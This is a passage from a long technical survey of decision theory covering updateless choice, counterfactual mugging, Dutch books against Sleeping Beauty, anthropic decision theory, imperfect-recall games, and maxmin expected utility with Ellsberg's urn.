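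A mathematical question has only one correct answer, so only one of the possible vectors can be real, but this isn't enough to justify independence here. The same argument would apply to possible worlds, and Dai's theory allows an agent to care about how its results in different worlds fit together. The theory would need some other reason to forbid this for the possible answers to a calculation.

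The theory also has trouble with agents who care especially about themselves. Dai removed "I" and "here" from it because he found such terms too hard to reason about. In 2024 he wrote that people plausibly do have such values, and that these may not be easy to translate into preferences about whole worlds. He added that the theory is hard or impossible for people to use, because they don't have access to the program that describes them.

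### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known test case for updateless choice is counterfactual mugging, the coin game from the discussion of money pumps. The predictor, usually called Omega, asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $Z, provided Omega predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. In Dai's version, Z is $10,000. The coin has landed tails.

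An agent that considers only what can still happen will again refuse. According to LessWrong, causal and evidential agents normally refuse, though both would agree to pay if asked early enough. The evidential agent would commit at any time before it learns how the coin landed, but the causal agent would commit only before Omega examines it to make the prediction, because after that its decision can no longer affect the prediction.

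A commenter in the 2009 thread argued that the best program to write before seeing the coin is one that pays, while the best one to write afterwards keeps the money. The reply was that any rule you could adopt after seeing the coin could have been in your program from the start, as an instruction for what to do on tails. The commenter then split the puzzle into two easy problems. In the first, you write a program that prints 0 or 1, and you lose $100 if it prints 1. In the second, if it prints 1, you either gain $10,000 or lose $100, with equal probability. You should print 0 in the first problem and 1 in the second, and the commenter saw no reason why a single program should be best for both. The only reply was that the theory was still a work in progress. A program can include an instruction for tails from the start, but which of the two problems you should be solving once you have seen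 tails depends on the dynamic rule.

An agent that chooses its policy from the standpoint before the toss still needs a rule for evaluating policies. Refusing is worth nothing, while paying gives an even chance of gaining Z or losing $100. If utility is linear in money, the expected utility of paying is (Z − 100)/2, so the agent pays if Z is above $100. If the agent instead uses risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p², it counts the loss in full and adds a quarter of the difference between the two outcomes. Paying is then worth −100 + (Z + 100)/4 = (Z − 300)/4, so the agent pays only if Z is above $300.

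| Agent | Value of the policy or act of paying | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Decides after seeing tails | −100 | Never |
| Updateless, expected utility | (Z − 100)/2 | Z above $100 |
| Updateless, risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² | (Z − 300)/4 | Z above $300 |

If Z is $200, two updateless agents with the same beliefs about Omega and the same utility for money choose differently. Both fit Dai's general framework. The risk-weighted agent's utility function on vectors is the worse of the two results plus a quarter of the difference between them, so it does not value the heads world and the tails world separately. Choosing policies in advance makes an agent updateless, but it doesn't determine how much weight to give the branch in which the agent loses.

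### Many independent lotteries

In *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009), Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent that doesn't follow the axiom should still treat enough separate lotteries almost as an expected utility maximiser would, even if it evaluates a single lottery differently. This is because the total result of many independent lotteries is usually close to its average.

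Armstrong keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, and assumes that the agent already has a utility function for outcomes. This is a substantial assumption, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof uses independence to construct that function. He then replaces independence with two conditions, in which the mean and spread of a lottery are measured in utility:

- Standard deviation bound: a lottery whose spread is small enough compared with its positive mean is almost as good as getting the mean for certain. More exactly, for every ε above 0 there is some δ above 0 such that any lottery with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation below δμ is better than (1−ε)μ for certain.
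- No love of risk: a lottery with a positive mean is never better than getting its mean for certain.

Now suppose the agent can accept or refuse each of n independent lotteries, each with mean β > 0 and a standard deviation below some fixed K. If the agent accepts them all, the total has mean nβ and a standard deviation less than K√n. The mean grows faster, so for large enough n the standard deviation is below δ times the mean. By the standard deviation bound, accepting everything is then better than getting (1−ε)nβ for certain. If the agent refuses more than a fraction ε of the lotteries, the mean of the rest is less than (1−ε)nβ. Since the agent doesn't love risk, this is worse than accepting them all. The proportion of lotteries the agent must accept therefore approaches 1 as n grows.

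Armstrong extends the result to lotteries with different means, as long as every mean is above some fixed positive value. The agent must then accept lotteries whose means add up to nearly all of the total mean on offer.

For example, an agent with linear utility that uses the rank-dependent rule with r(p) = p² refuses a fair coin toss that gains 14 or loses 10. The toss has a mean of 2, but its value under the rule is −10 + 24/4 = −4. If the agent can accept 100 such tosses together, the total has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 120. The value of this package under the rule is about 132, so the agent prefers accepting all the tosses to refusing them all.

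The result depends on the agent evaluating all the lotteries together. If it considered each toss separately, it would refuse them all. The result also requires that the outcomes add together. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that wealth often compounds instead, as in the proportional bets of ergodicity economics. The average of many compounding outcomes doesn't have the same significance as the average of many additive ones.

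Copies of an agent can easily violate the condition that the lotteries are independent. Suppose 100 copies accept the bet above, but a single coin toss determines the result for all of them. Together they either gain 1,400 or lose 1,000. The mean is still 200, but the standard deviation is 1,200 instead of 120, and under the rule the package is worth −1,000 + 2,400/4 = −400. Adding more copies increases the mean and the spread in the same proportion, so this agent has no reason to accept, however many copies there are. Armstrong's result covers copies that each toss their own coin for separate, additive payoffs. It does not cover Sleeping Beauty's two wakings after tails, where one coin toss determines both bets, or the vaccine problem, where the copies' payoffs are not additive.

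## Beliefs and choice rules that agree with the best policy (2010 to 2024)

An updateless agent does not need to estimate how likely it is to be at a particular location. But most philosophers who write about Sleeping Beauty expect her to form a belief about this when she wakes and to act on it. Her choices then depend on how confident she is that the coin landed heads, and on whether she treats her present choice as evidence of what she does at her other waking. Some combinations of belief and choice rule lead her to accept bets that lose money however the coin lands, while others lead her to do exactly what she would have planned on Sunday.

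### Avoiding a sure loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time and that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock devised one in 2004 against Beauties who give heads a probability of 1/2. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At every waking, he offers a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If Beauty accepts every bet, she ends up with −15 + 10 = −5 dollars after heads and 15 − 10 − 10 = −5 dollars after tails.

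The Sunday bet is fair, so a few extra cents will persuade her to take it. In the thesis *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, a chapter of which became a paper in 2010, Briggs (2009) worked out which versions of Beauty also take the waking bet. A causal agent considers only the bet in front of her. If she gives heads a probability of 1/2, the bet is worth 10/2 − 10/2 = 0, and a few extra cents will again persuade her. An evidential agent assumes that after tails she takes the bet on both days and loses $20. With the same probability for heads, she values the bet at 10/2 − 20/2 = −5, so she refuses it.

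Briggs found a second Dutch book that works against evidential agents who assign heads a probability of 1/3. The Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and the waking bet loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. The agent again loses $5 in total whether the coin lands heads or tails. The table shows the value of each waking bet to each kind of agent, before the extra cents.

| Agent | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
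|---|---|---|
| Causal, heads 1/2 | 0 | −7.50 |
| Causal, heads 1/3 | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| Evidential, heads 1/2 | −5 | −5 |
| Evidential, heads 1/3 | −10 | 0 |

Causal agents with credence 1/3 in heads and evidential agents with credence 1/2 refuse both waking bets. Briggs proved that neither can fall for any Dutch book of this kind. Let P(W) be the probability of world W before the experiment, N(W) the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and X(W) what a bet pays at each waking. The causal agent's credence in W is proportional to P(W)N(W), and she multiplies it by X(W). The evidential agent's credence in W is P(W), and she multiplies it by the total payoff, N(W)X(W). Both accept the bet exactly when the sum of P(W)N(W)X(W) over all worlds is positive. They therefore bet like someone offered a single bet that pays N(W)X(W) in each world W, and Paul Teller had shown in 1973 that such a person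 is safe from Dutch books if she updates her beliefs in the standard way.

A Dutch book must not rely on hiding anything from the agent. Joseph Halpern proposed one against a credence of 1/3 in heads. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on heads at even odds. On Monday, she takes a second bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails. She seems bound to lose $5. But if the bookmaker offers the second bet only on Monday, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so she raises her credence in heads to 1/2 and refuses. If he offers it at every waking, she takes it twice after tails and gains $5 overall. Hitchcock's bookmaker avoids this problem because he could sleep and wake alongside Beauty, forgetting what she forgets, and still make all his offers.

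Evidential choice doesn't protect every version of the answer 1/2 from a sure loss. Lewis thought that Beauty should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed that a bookmaker can exploit this by telling her the day. Suppose she takes Hitchcock's Sunday bet, and on Monday, after telling her the day, the bookmaker offers her a second bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. At a credence of 2/3 the second bet is fair, but the two bets together lose her $5 either way. She makes the second bet only once, so causal and evidential agents value it alike. Briggs's version, called double halving, keeps her credence in heads at 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday.

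Some causal decision theorists accept the loss from Hitchcock's bets. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* considers a bet on which an evidential Beauty wins $60 on heads and loses $80 in total on tails. With a credence of 1/2, she values the bet at −$10 and refuses it. The paper argues that this value measures only how welcome the news of her betting would be, and that a rational agent should look at what her choice causes. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would also take a second box containing $1,000. Causal agents take both boxes because the prediction is already made, and they usually leave with $1,000. Someone who finds that acceptable has little reason to be troubled by the loss from Hitchcock's bets.

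Others blame causal decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses Briggs's version of Hitchcock's bets in defending the answer 1/2, and argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for this problem. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) argues that, in a generalised version of the problem, causal agents who answer 1/3 also face a sure loss. If the argument works, a causal agent is open to a sure loss with either answer. The paper attributes this to causal decision theory letting outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence the decision.

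### Rooms of different colours

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Suppose instead that she tosses a coin ten times whenever she wakes. She wakes twice after tails, which gives her two chances to produce any particular sequence, so that sequence is almost twice as likely to turn up after tails as after heads. Under Briggs's rule for halvers, Beauty learns that the sequence turned up at some waking, and her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to almost exactly 1/3. Briggs counts this change against the answer 1/2, because the ten tosses have nothing to do with the original coin.

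Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, used a similar change to attack evidential choice. Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second fair coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. If she wakes in a white room, three sequences are possible: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains one white waking, so halvers and thirders can both give each sequence probability 1/3. The probability that Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's is then 2/3.

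On Sunday, the bookmaker offers a bet that wins 22 if the second coin lands "grey" and loses 20 if it lands "opposite". In each white or black room, he offers a bet that loses 24 on "grey" and wins 9 on "opposite". Accepting every bet loses 2 whether the coin lands "grey" (22 − 24 = −2) or "opposite" (−20 + 9 + 9 = −2). Everyone accepts the Sunday bet, which is worth 1 on average. In a white room, a causal agent values the second bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An evidential agent reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she also accepts in a black one, so she values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts.

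Judged on Sunday, the policy of accepting in both kinds of room is worth 18/2 − 24/2 = −3. The evidential agent values this policy more highly after seeing white, because that rules out the sequence black then grey, the only one in which accepting in a black room loses money. She therefore counts what she would gain in black rooms but not what she would lose there.

The argument works only if Beauty's choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. An evidential agent could deny this and treat her choice as evidence only about wakings in which she has exactly the same information. She would then refuse the bet. Conitzer finds the denial unreasonable. We could suppose that a brain scan has shown Beauty that the colour of a room has no effect on how she decides, and the argument still works if she is only 99% sure that she would choose the same way in both rooms. It also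 works without memory loss, because two psychologically identical Beauties who share a bank account and wake in separate rooms can lose money in the same way.

An evidential agent can also avoid the loss by keeping the correlation between the rooms but not updating on the colour. She then compares whole policies using Sunday's probabilities, gets −3 for accepting, and refuses. The loss comes from combining updated beliefs with responsibility for acts in rooms that her evidence affects differently.

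### The price of a coupon

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, a 2011 paper revised in 2017, Armstrong tried to settle what Beauty should do without settling what she should believe. He uses only the ordinary probability of the coin, her utility function and the fact that her copies are identical, together with three principles:

- Anthropic diachronic consistency: an agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless its later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences.
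- Irrelevant outside details: if identical agents face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, how they came to be there makes no difference.
- Irrelevant inside details: if the decisions of identical agents are linked, only the combinations that can actually occur matter, along with each agent's utility in them.

Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants money for some cause, she adds up her gains and losses across wakings. A plan to buy brings −x after heads and 2(1−x) after tails, an expected gain of 1 − 3x/2, so on Sunday she would commit to buying at any price below £2/3. If she cares about the average welfare of her wakings, the plan brings −x after heads and 1−x after tails, and she should pay at most £1/2.

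The first principle covers both cases. The second extends them to a version in which nobody exists on Sunday and a machine creates one agent after heads and two after tails. Armstrong reasons that the agents should choose as they would if an earlier Beauty had existed to make the plan.

Selfish agents need the third principle because copies that each want the money for themselves do not share preferences. In an example with two possible agents, Beauty and Snow White, each is equally likely to be the only one created after heads. A physically selfish Beauty does not care what happens if only Snow White exists. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whichever of them exists after heads, since their minds are the same, but after tails she cares only about her own payoff.

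| What Beauty cares about | Average value of buying at £x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, or the total welfare of all copies | 2(1−x)/2 − x/2 | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of the copies | (1−x)/2 − x/2 | £1/2 |
| Herself, physically | (1−x)/2 − x/4 | £2/3 |
| Herself, psychologically | (1−x)/2 − x/2 | £1/2 |

The price for an agent who averages also depends on how many other people she includes. With n others in the average, it is 2(1+n)/(4+3n) pounds, which is 50p with no others, about 65p with ten, and close to 67p with a large population.

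Armstrong concedes that a causal decision theorist could object to the third principle, because linking the copies' decisions seems to bring in evidential reasoning. He answers that any agent, even a causal decision theorist, would want others to follow the principle, including its own future copies. This is a good reason to adopt the principle before the copies exist, but it is less persuasive to a selfish copy that already exists and regards the other copy's decision as fixed.

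For agents that aren't identical, Armstrong uses linkings, which are restrictions on the combinations of decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, the belief that both will choose alike is self-confirming because it leads both to cooperate, while the belief that they will choose differently leads both to defect and so turns out false. An agent following anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given the linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

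Suppose each copy has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which makes the coupon worth 5p more to it. The copies can still rely on deciding alike if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above it. In between, neither buys, but they can't assume this when deciding, because if they assumed they would decide alike, only the one that likes the colour might buy. Armstrong recommends the theory for such agents as a practical arrangement and does not claim that it is uniquely rational. Agents that differ may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, a problem he leaves open.

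### Separating belief from responsibility

Different combinations of credence, choice rule and values can lead Beauty to pay the same price. A causal Beauty who gives heads 1/2 pays at most 50p for the coupon, but so does an evidential Beauty who gives heads 1/2 and cares about average welfare. Even when Beauty wants to maximise her total winnings, causal choice with a credence of 1/3 in heads and evidential choice with 1/2 rank all her bets alike, and so do many combinations in between.

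Suppose she gives heads probability h, divides the rest equally between the two tails wakings, and takes a share k of the responsibility for what she does at the other waking. The share k is 0 for a causal agent and 1 for an evidential agent. If a bet pays x on heads and y at each tails waking, she values it at hx + (1−h)(1+k)y when she wakes and at x/2 + y on Sunday. These formulas rank bets in the same order if (1−h)(1+k) = 2h, which is true of every row below.

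| Credence in heads | Share of responsibility for the other waking |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 2/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 |

These agents still accept the same bets as one another when the terms change. Suppose only Monday's bet counts. After tails, the present waking has an even chance of being Monday's. The causal agent in the first row values the bet at x/3 + y/3, and the evidential agent in the last row values it at x/2 + y/2. The agent in the middle row values it at 2x/5 + 3y/10 for her own bet plus a third of 3y/10 for the other one, which comes to 2x/5 + 2y/5. All three give heads and tails equal weight. Conitzer explains that the number of wakings can enter the calculation through the credence or the payoff, and that only their product affects which bets the agent accepts.

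The most accurate credence for Beauty depends on whether we add or average the penalties for error at her wakings. Suppose she states a credence h in heads at each waking and receives a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, (1−h)² after heads and h² after tails. If we add the penalties at all her wakings, the expected total is (1−h)²/2 + h², which is lowest at h = 1/3. If we average them within each world, the expected penalty is (1−h)²/2 + h²/2, which is lowest at h = 1/2. Briggs argues that causal agents should use the total and evidential agents the average. This gives the same pairs of belief and choice rule as the bets did, and choosing between them by accuracy would require an independent reason to add or to average.

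### From whole policies to single choices

Bets whose payoffs simply add up are a special case. In general, the result of an act at one waking may depend on what the agent does at the others, as it does for the absent-minded driver. To compare choices at a waking with the best policy in such problems, we need to extend both answers to Sleeping Beauty.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes two standards that theorists have proposed as alternatives to ex ante optimality. One combines causal choice with generalised thirding, which counts expected visits to each location, as the driver did to get 3/5 for the first exit. The other combines evidential choice with generalised double halving. This method rules out histories that contain no waking like the present one, keeps the relative probabilities of the rest,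 and divides each remaining history's probability among its wakings of that kind.

In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer characterised exactly which policies meet the causal standard. Aumann's group had applied this standard to the driver, who had to be willing to carry out his plan at one exit given that he followed it at the other. Cooper and colleagues restate the theorem for an agent whose situations all look alike, with V as the expected utility of a policy as judged in advance. A policy meets the causal standard with generalised thirding if and only if no small shift of probability towards a single act would raise V to first order. Ex ante optimal policies therefore always meet it, as Piccione and Rubinstein had proved, but so do policies at lower peaks of V and sometimes even those at its lowest point.

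Suppose two copies each choose A or B. They get 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If each chooses A with probability p, using its own coin, then

V = 3p² + (1−p)² = 4p² − 2p + 1,

and its slope is 8p − 2. Three policies pass the test:

- Always A, worth 3. Each copy would get nothing by switching to B alone.
- Always B, worth 1. Each copy would get nothing by switching to A alone.
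- A with probability 1/4, worth 3/4. Given what the other copy does, A and B are each worth 3/4, so neither is an improvement.

The last of these is the worst policy available, so causal choice with thirding is compatible with the best policy but does not lead the agent to it.

Evidential choice with double halving does better here. The agent assumes that its copy follows whatever policy it now adopts, so it maximises V directly and always chooses A. It also chooses the best policy in any other problem with a single kind of situation. Its policy for that situation cannot affect whether it reaches it for the first time, so the best policy given that it has arrived is also the best one judged in advance.

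With several kinds of situation, this implication also holds in only one direction. An ex ante optimal policy still passes, because no change in one kind of situation can improve it. But a suboptimal policy may also pass if improving it requires changes in two kinds of situation at once. For example, an agent described earlier sees a coin land heads or tails and gets the $10 or $20 it chooses only if it would have made the same choice after the other result. If it plans to choose $10 after both, switching to $20 after heads alone would leave it with nothing. For the implication to hold, the agent must also treat its choice after heads as no evidence about its choice after tails. If it treats choices in different situations as evidence for each other while still updating its beliefs, it may depart even from an optimal policy, as Conitzer's coloured rooms example shows.

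### Treating predictions as copies

These results cover exact copies, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem may only resemble the agent. Cooper and colleagues asked whether a causal agent could still find the best policy acceptable if it thought it might be part of the prediction.

Suppose the predictor simulates the agent, and the agent gives probability 1/2 to being the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to put $1 million there. If it is the real agent, taking only the closed box costs it $1,000. On average, taking only the closed box is better by $499,500, so a causal agent does that. This argument requires the simulation to care how much money the real agent gets.

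A predictor that is right only 75% of the time might toss a coin, run the simulation if the coin lands tails, and otherwise fill the box at random. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one decision after heads and two after tails. By thirding, the agent has a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, so taking one box is better by 1,000,000/3 − 2,000/3, or about $332,667. In advance, one box is worth $750,000 and two boxes $251,000, a difference of $499,000. This difference is 1.5 times as large because the agent makes 1.5 decisions on average.

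In the general model, various parts of the world depend on the agent's policy through dependence functions. The example that Cooper and colleagues use is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

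F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3.

A simulation model reproduces this formula. At each decision, Theodora runs three independent simulations of Dorothea. With probability 5/6 she then does what the majority did, and with probability 1/6 she does the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea, by thirding, assigns probability 6/7 to being in a simulation.

If both sisters cooperate, Dorothea gets 3, and if both defect, she gets 2. If only she defects, she gets 5, and if only she cooperates, she gets 0. The expected utility of her policy is 2(1−p) + 3F(p)². Three policies pass the causal test in this model: cooperating with probability about 0.88, which is the best policy available and worth about 2.19; always defecting, which is worth about 2.08; and cooperating with probability about 0.36, which is the worst policy of all and worth about 1.68.

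This method works only if a finite number of sampled acts can reproduce the dependence. Such sampling gives a polynomial in p, so it can't reproduce a formula such as F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1). Cooper and colleagues therefore offer two extensions. The first uses a series of simulation models that approximate the real dependence increasingly well, which is possible whenever the dependence is continuous. Some policies that pass the causal test in these models then approach the best policies of the original problem. The second lets the kind of simulation vary with the agent's policy, so that it matches how the dependence changes near that policy. This requires the dependence function to be differentiable, and every ex ante optimal policy then passes the test.

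They also propose a method without simulations, called Generalised Generalised Thirding. It gives the agent a probability of being at each location, including those that belong to the predictor or the twin, and a rule for how the agent's act affects what happens there. For example, choosing to cooperate might make the twin cooperate with probability 5/6. The method works for any differentiable dependence and permits the same policies as the third simulation method. Like that method, it rules out only policies that a small change would improve, so it can permit bad ones.

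No theory of this kind covers every problem. Suppose a predictor gives the agent $1 million if its policy is to choose A with probability exactly 1/2, and the agent gets another $1 if it actually chooses A. The best policy is 1/2. A causal agent is willing to choose B half the time only if it believes that choosing B makes the million slightly more likely. If the extra dollar went with B instead, 1/2 would still be best, but the agent would need the opposite belief. Cooper and colleagues do not let beliefs about location depend on utilities, so the agent must have the same belief in both versions, and no belief works for both unless the agent is certain that it isn't the one choosing. They show that for some problems with discontinuous dependence, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief works.

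The agents' acts must also be independent of each other once their policies are fixed. Suppose instead that one shared coin always makes two copies act alike. They get 2 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B, and they would get 3 if they could choose differently. The best policy is to always choose A. But a causal agent holds the other copy's act fixed at A and so prefers B, whichever copy it thinks it is.

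### What the best policy leaves open

For a Beauty who maximises her expected total winnings, the best policy is to buy the coupon at any price below £2/3. She can arrive at this policy by using causal decision theory with a credence of 1/3, evidential decision theory with a credence of 1/2, or any mixture of the two in the right proportion. She can also choose the policy on Sunday and have no belief about the day. An axiom that requires her to follow the ex ante optimal policy determines what she does, but not which of these methods she uses.

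The choice between the two packages would matter more if Beauty gave up the independence axiom. Suppose she uses risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p². On Sunday, a plan to buy at £x is worth −x + (2−x)/4, so she should pay at most 40p. An evidential Beauty with a credence of 1/2 makes the same calculation when she wakes. A causal Beauty with a credence of 1/3 in heads gives the coupon's £1 a weight of (2/3)², or 4/9, and pays up to about 44p, so at 42p she buys against her Sunday plan. Under expected utility, doubling a probability has the same effect as doubling a payoff, so a higher credence in tails can replace taking responsibility for both purchases. This equivalence fails with risk weights, and someone who knew Beauty's r from ordinary gambles could tell which package she used from the highest price she would pay.

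As in counterfactual mugging, the best policy depends on the evaluation rule. In problems with predictors, it also depends on what adopting a policy is assumed to change. Cooper and colleagues evaluate policies evidentially, so the best plan for an agent in Newcomb's problem is to take one box. If the predictor based its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent planning at any later time would prefer a policy of taking both boxes.

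## Judging policies by the worst of several probability distributions (1989 to 2026)

To find the best policy on Sunday, Sleeping Beauty needs the probability that the coin lands heads. The coin is fair, so the probability is one half, but in many problems an agent has no good grounds for any exact number. Under maxmin expected utility, the agent keeps a set of probability distributions and scores each act or policy by its lowest expected utility over the set. This rule violates independence, but only for prospects whose probabilities the agent does not know. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning from 2020, extends the rule to problems with predictors and copies.

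### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. Most people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black. But most would also rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. The first preference suggests that red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite, so no single probability distribution fits both.

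Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately. Some, including Savage himself, kept to such choices after thinking them over, even though the choices violate Savage's axioms.

Independence applies here to mixtures of bets. Suppose the agent holds an even mixture of a bet on red and a bet on yellow, meaning that a coin tossed after the draw decides which bet counts. The agent has a 1/2 chance of winning if the ball is red or yellow and no chance if it is black. An even mixture of "red or yellow" and no bet gives the same chances. Likewise, an even mixture of "black" and "yellow" gives the same chances as an even mixture of "black or yellow" and no bet. An agent that prefers "red" to "black" and obeys independence must therefore prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

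Howard Raiffa defended independence in 1961 with another coin toss. In the first of two packages, heads gives the agent the bet on red and tails gives it the bet on black or yellow. In the second, heads gives it the bet on black and tails gives it the bet on red or yellow. An agent with the usual preferences will prefer the first package's bet however the coin lands. Yet both packages win with probability 1/2 whatever colour the ball is. A trader could exploit this preference in the same way as in the coin toss between Allais's lotteries. Ellsberg answered that either the coin had changed the original problem, making Raiffa's case irrelevant, or the preferences that Raiffa found compelling in the new problem were not compelling.

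### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, gave axioms for the usual preferences. An act assigns a lottery with known probabilities to every state of the world, such as the colour of the ball. A constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. Four of their axioms are standard: the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, they are continuous, an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the agent is not indifferent between all acts. The other two replace independence:

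- Certainty independence: the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers pf + (1−p)h to pg + (1−p)h, for every constant act h and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Uncertainty aversion: if f and g are equally good, every mixture of them is at least as good as f.

In the urn argument, mixing with "no bet" is still allowed because it is a constant act, but mixing with a bet on yellow is not, because that bet can act as a hedge. If the urn has few black balls, it has many yellow ones, so a bet on yellow does well when a bet on black does badly. An even mixture of the two bets has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the proportion of black to yellow. Uncertainty aversion lets the agent prefer this mixture to either bet.

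The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent ranks acts by

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P,

where C is a closed convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and closed if it contains its boundary. The preferences determine C uniquely, and they determine the utility function up to its zero point and unit.

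The proof begins with constant acts, for which certainty independence amounts to full independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the utility function. Every other act is as good as some constant act, and its score is the utility of that constant act. Certainty independence implies that adding the same utility in every state adds that amount to the score, and that multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies the score by that number. Uncertainty aversion makes the score concave. A concave function with these properties is the minimum of a family of linear functions, and because better payoffs never lower the score, each linear function averages the utilities under some probability distribution.

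Suppose the agent believes that between 15 and 45 of the balls are black. The probability b of drawing black is then between 1/6 and 1/2, the probability of drawing yellow is 2/3 − b, and winning has utility 1.

| Bet | Expected utility for a given b | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 1/6 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

These values reproduce the usual choices. They do not help with Allais's lotteries, because the rule is the same as expected utility when the probabilities are known.

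In a related theory from the 1980s, Schmeidler gave events weights that need not add up like probabilities. For example, black and yellow might each have weight 1/6 while "black or yellow" has weight 2/3. If the weights satisfy a convexity condition, his rule gives the same values as maxmin expected utility over all the distributions that assign every event a probability of at least its weight.

### Why new information upsets the plan

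Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, used this urn, with other colours, to show what happens when information arrives in stages. Someone draws a ball and first tells the agent only whether it is yellow. Before hearing this, the agent prefers a bet on "black or yellow", whose worst-case probability of winning is 2/3, to a bet on "red or yellow", whose worst-case probability is 1/2.

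If the ball is not yellow, the agent updates each distribution in its set by the standard rule. The probability of black becomes b/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 1/3 to 3/5, and the probability of red ranges from 2/5 to 2/3. "Black or yellow" now wins only on black and scores 1/3, while "red or yellow" wins only on red and scores 2/5. The agent now prefers "red or yellow", so it abandons its plan. If the ball is yellow, both bets win and the agent is indifferent between them.

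The original bet was attractive because black and yellow hedge each other. The news removes that hedge, and a trader can exploit the agent's willingness to switch, as in the earlier money pump, since switching would turn a plan worth 2/3 into one worth 1/2. A resolute agent would keep its original bet.

Epstein and Schneider's solution is to restrict the set of distributions. They call a set rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with any other members' probabilities conditional on each piece of news. They prove that preferences satisfying Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every stage, together with some milder conditions, are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and the agent updates each member of the set separately.

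The set of distributions for the urn is not rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/2 to 5/6, and the probability of black given "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 3/5. A rectangular set must allow every combination of the two. In that set, the worst case for "black or yellow" combines 5/6 with 1/3, which gives a chance of 1 − 5/6 × 2/3 = 4/9. "Red or yellow" still has a worst-case chance of 1/2, so the agent prefers it from the start and never wants to switch.

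This consistency has serious drawbacks. The agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red, but the enlarged set includes distributions that give red any probability from 1/5 to 5/9. The agent also loses the preference that the theory was meant to explain. The enlargement also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If the agent were going to learn first whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular.

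Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic for the urn. They distinguish the probability laws an agent thinks possible from the set that represents its preferences, which may be larger because it also reflects reasoning backwards from later choices. Their approach works better when each step has its own uncertainty. In one example, a quantity goes up or down by one every period, and the agent knows only that the chance of going up lies in a certain interval. If the same interval applies after every history, the set of laws the agent thinks possible is already rectangular and doesn't need to be enlarged.

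Their agent satisfies tree consequentialism but avoids Hammond's conclusion because their theorem covers only one fixed order of information. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* explains that they had to limit the events on which the agent can update, because their strong form of consistency would otherwise reduce the theory to expected utility. Hammond's premise covers all finite trees, so it does not allow such a limit.

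### Updating that depends on the choice

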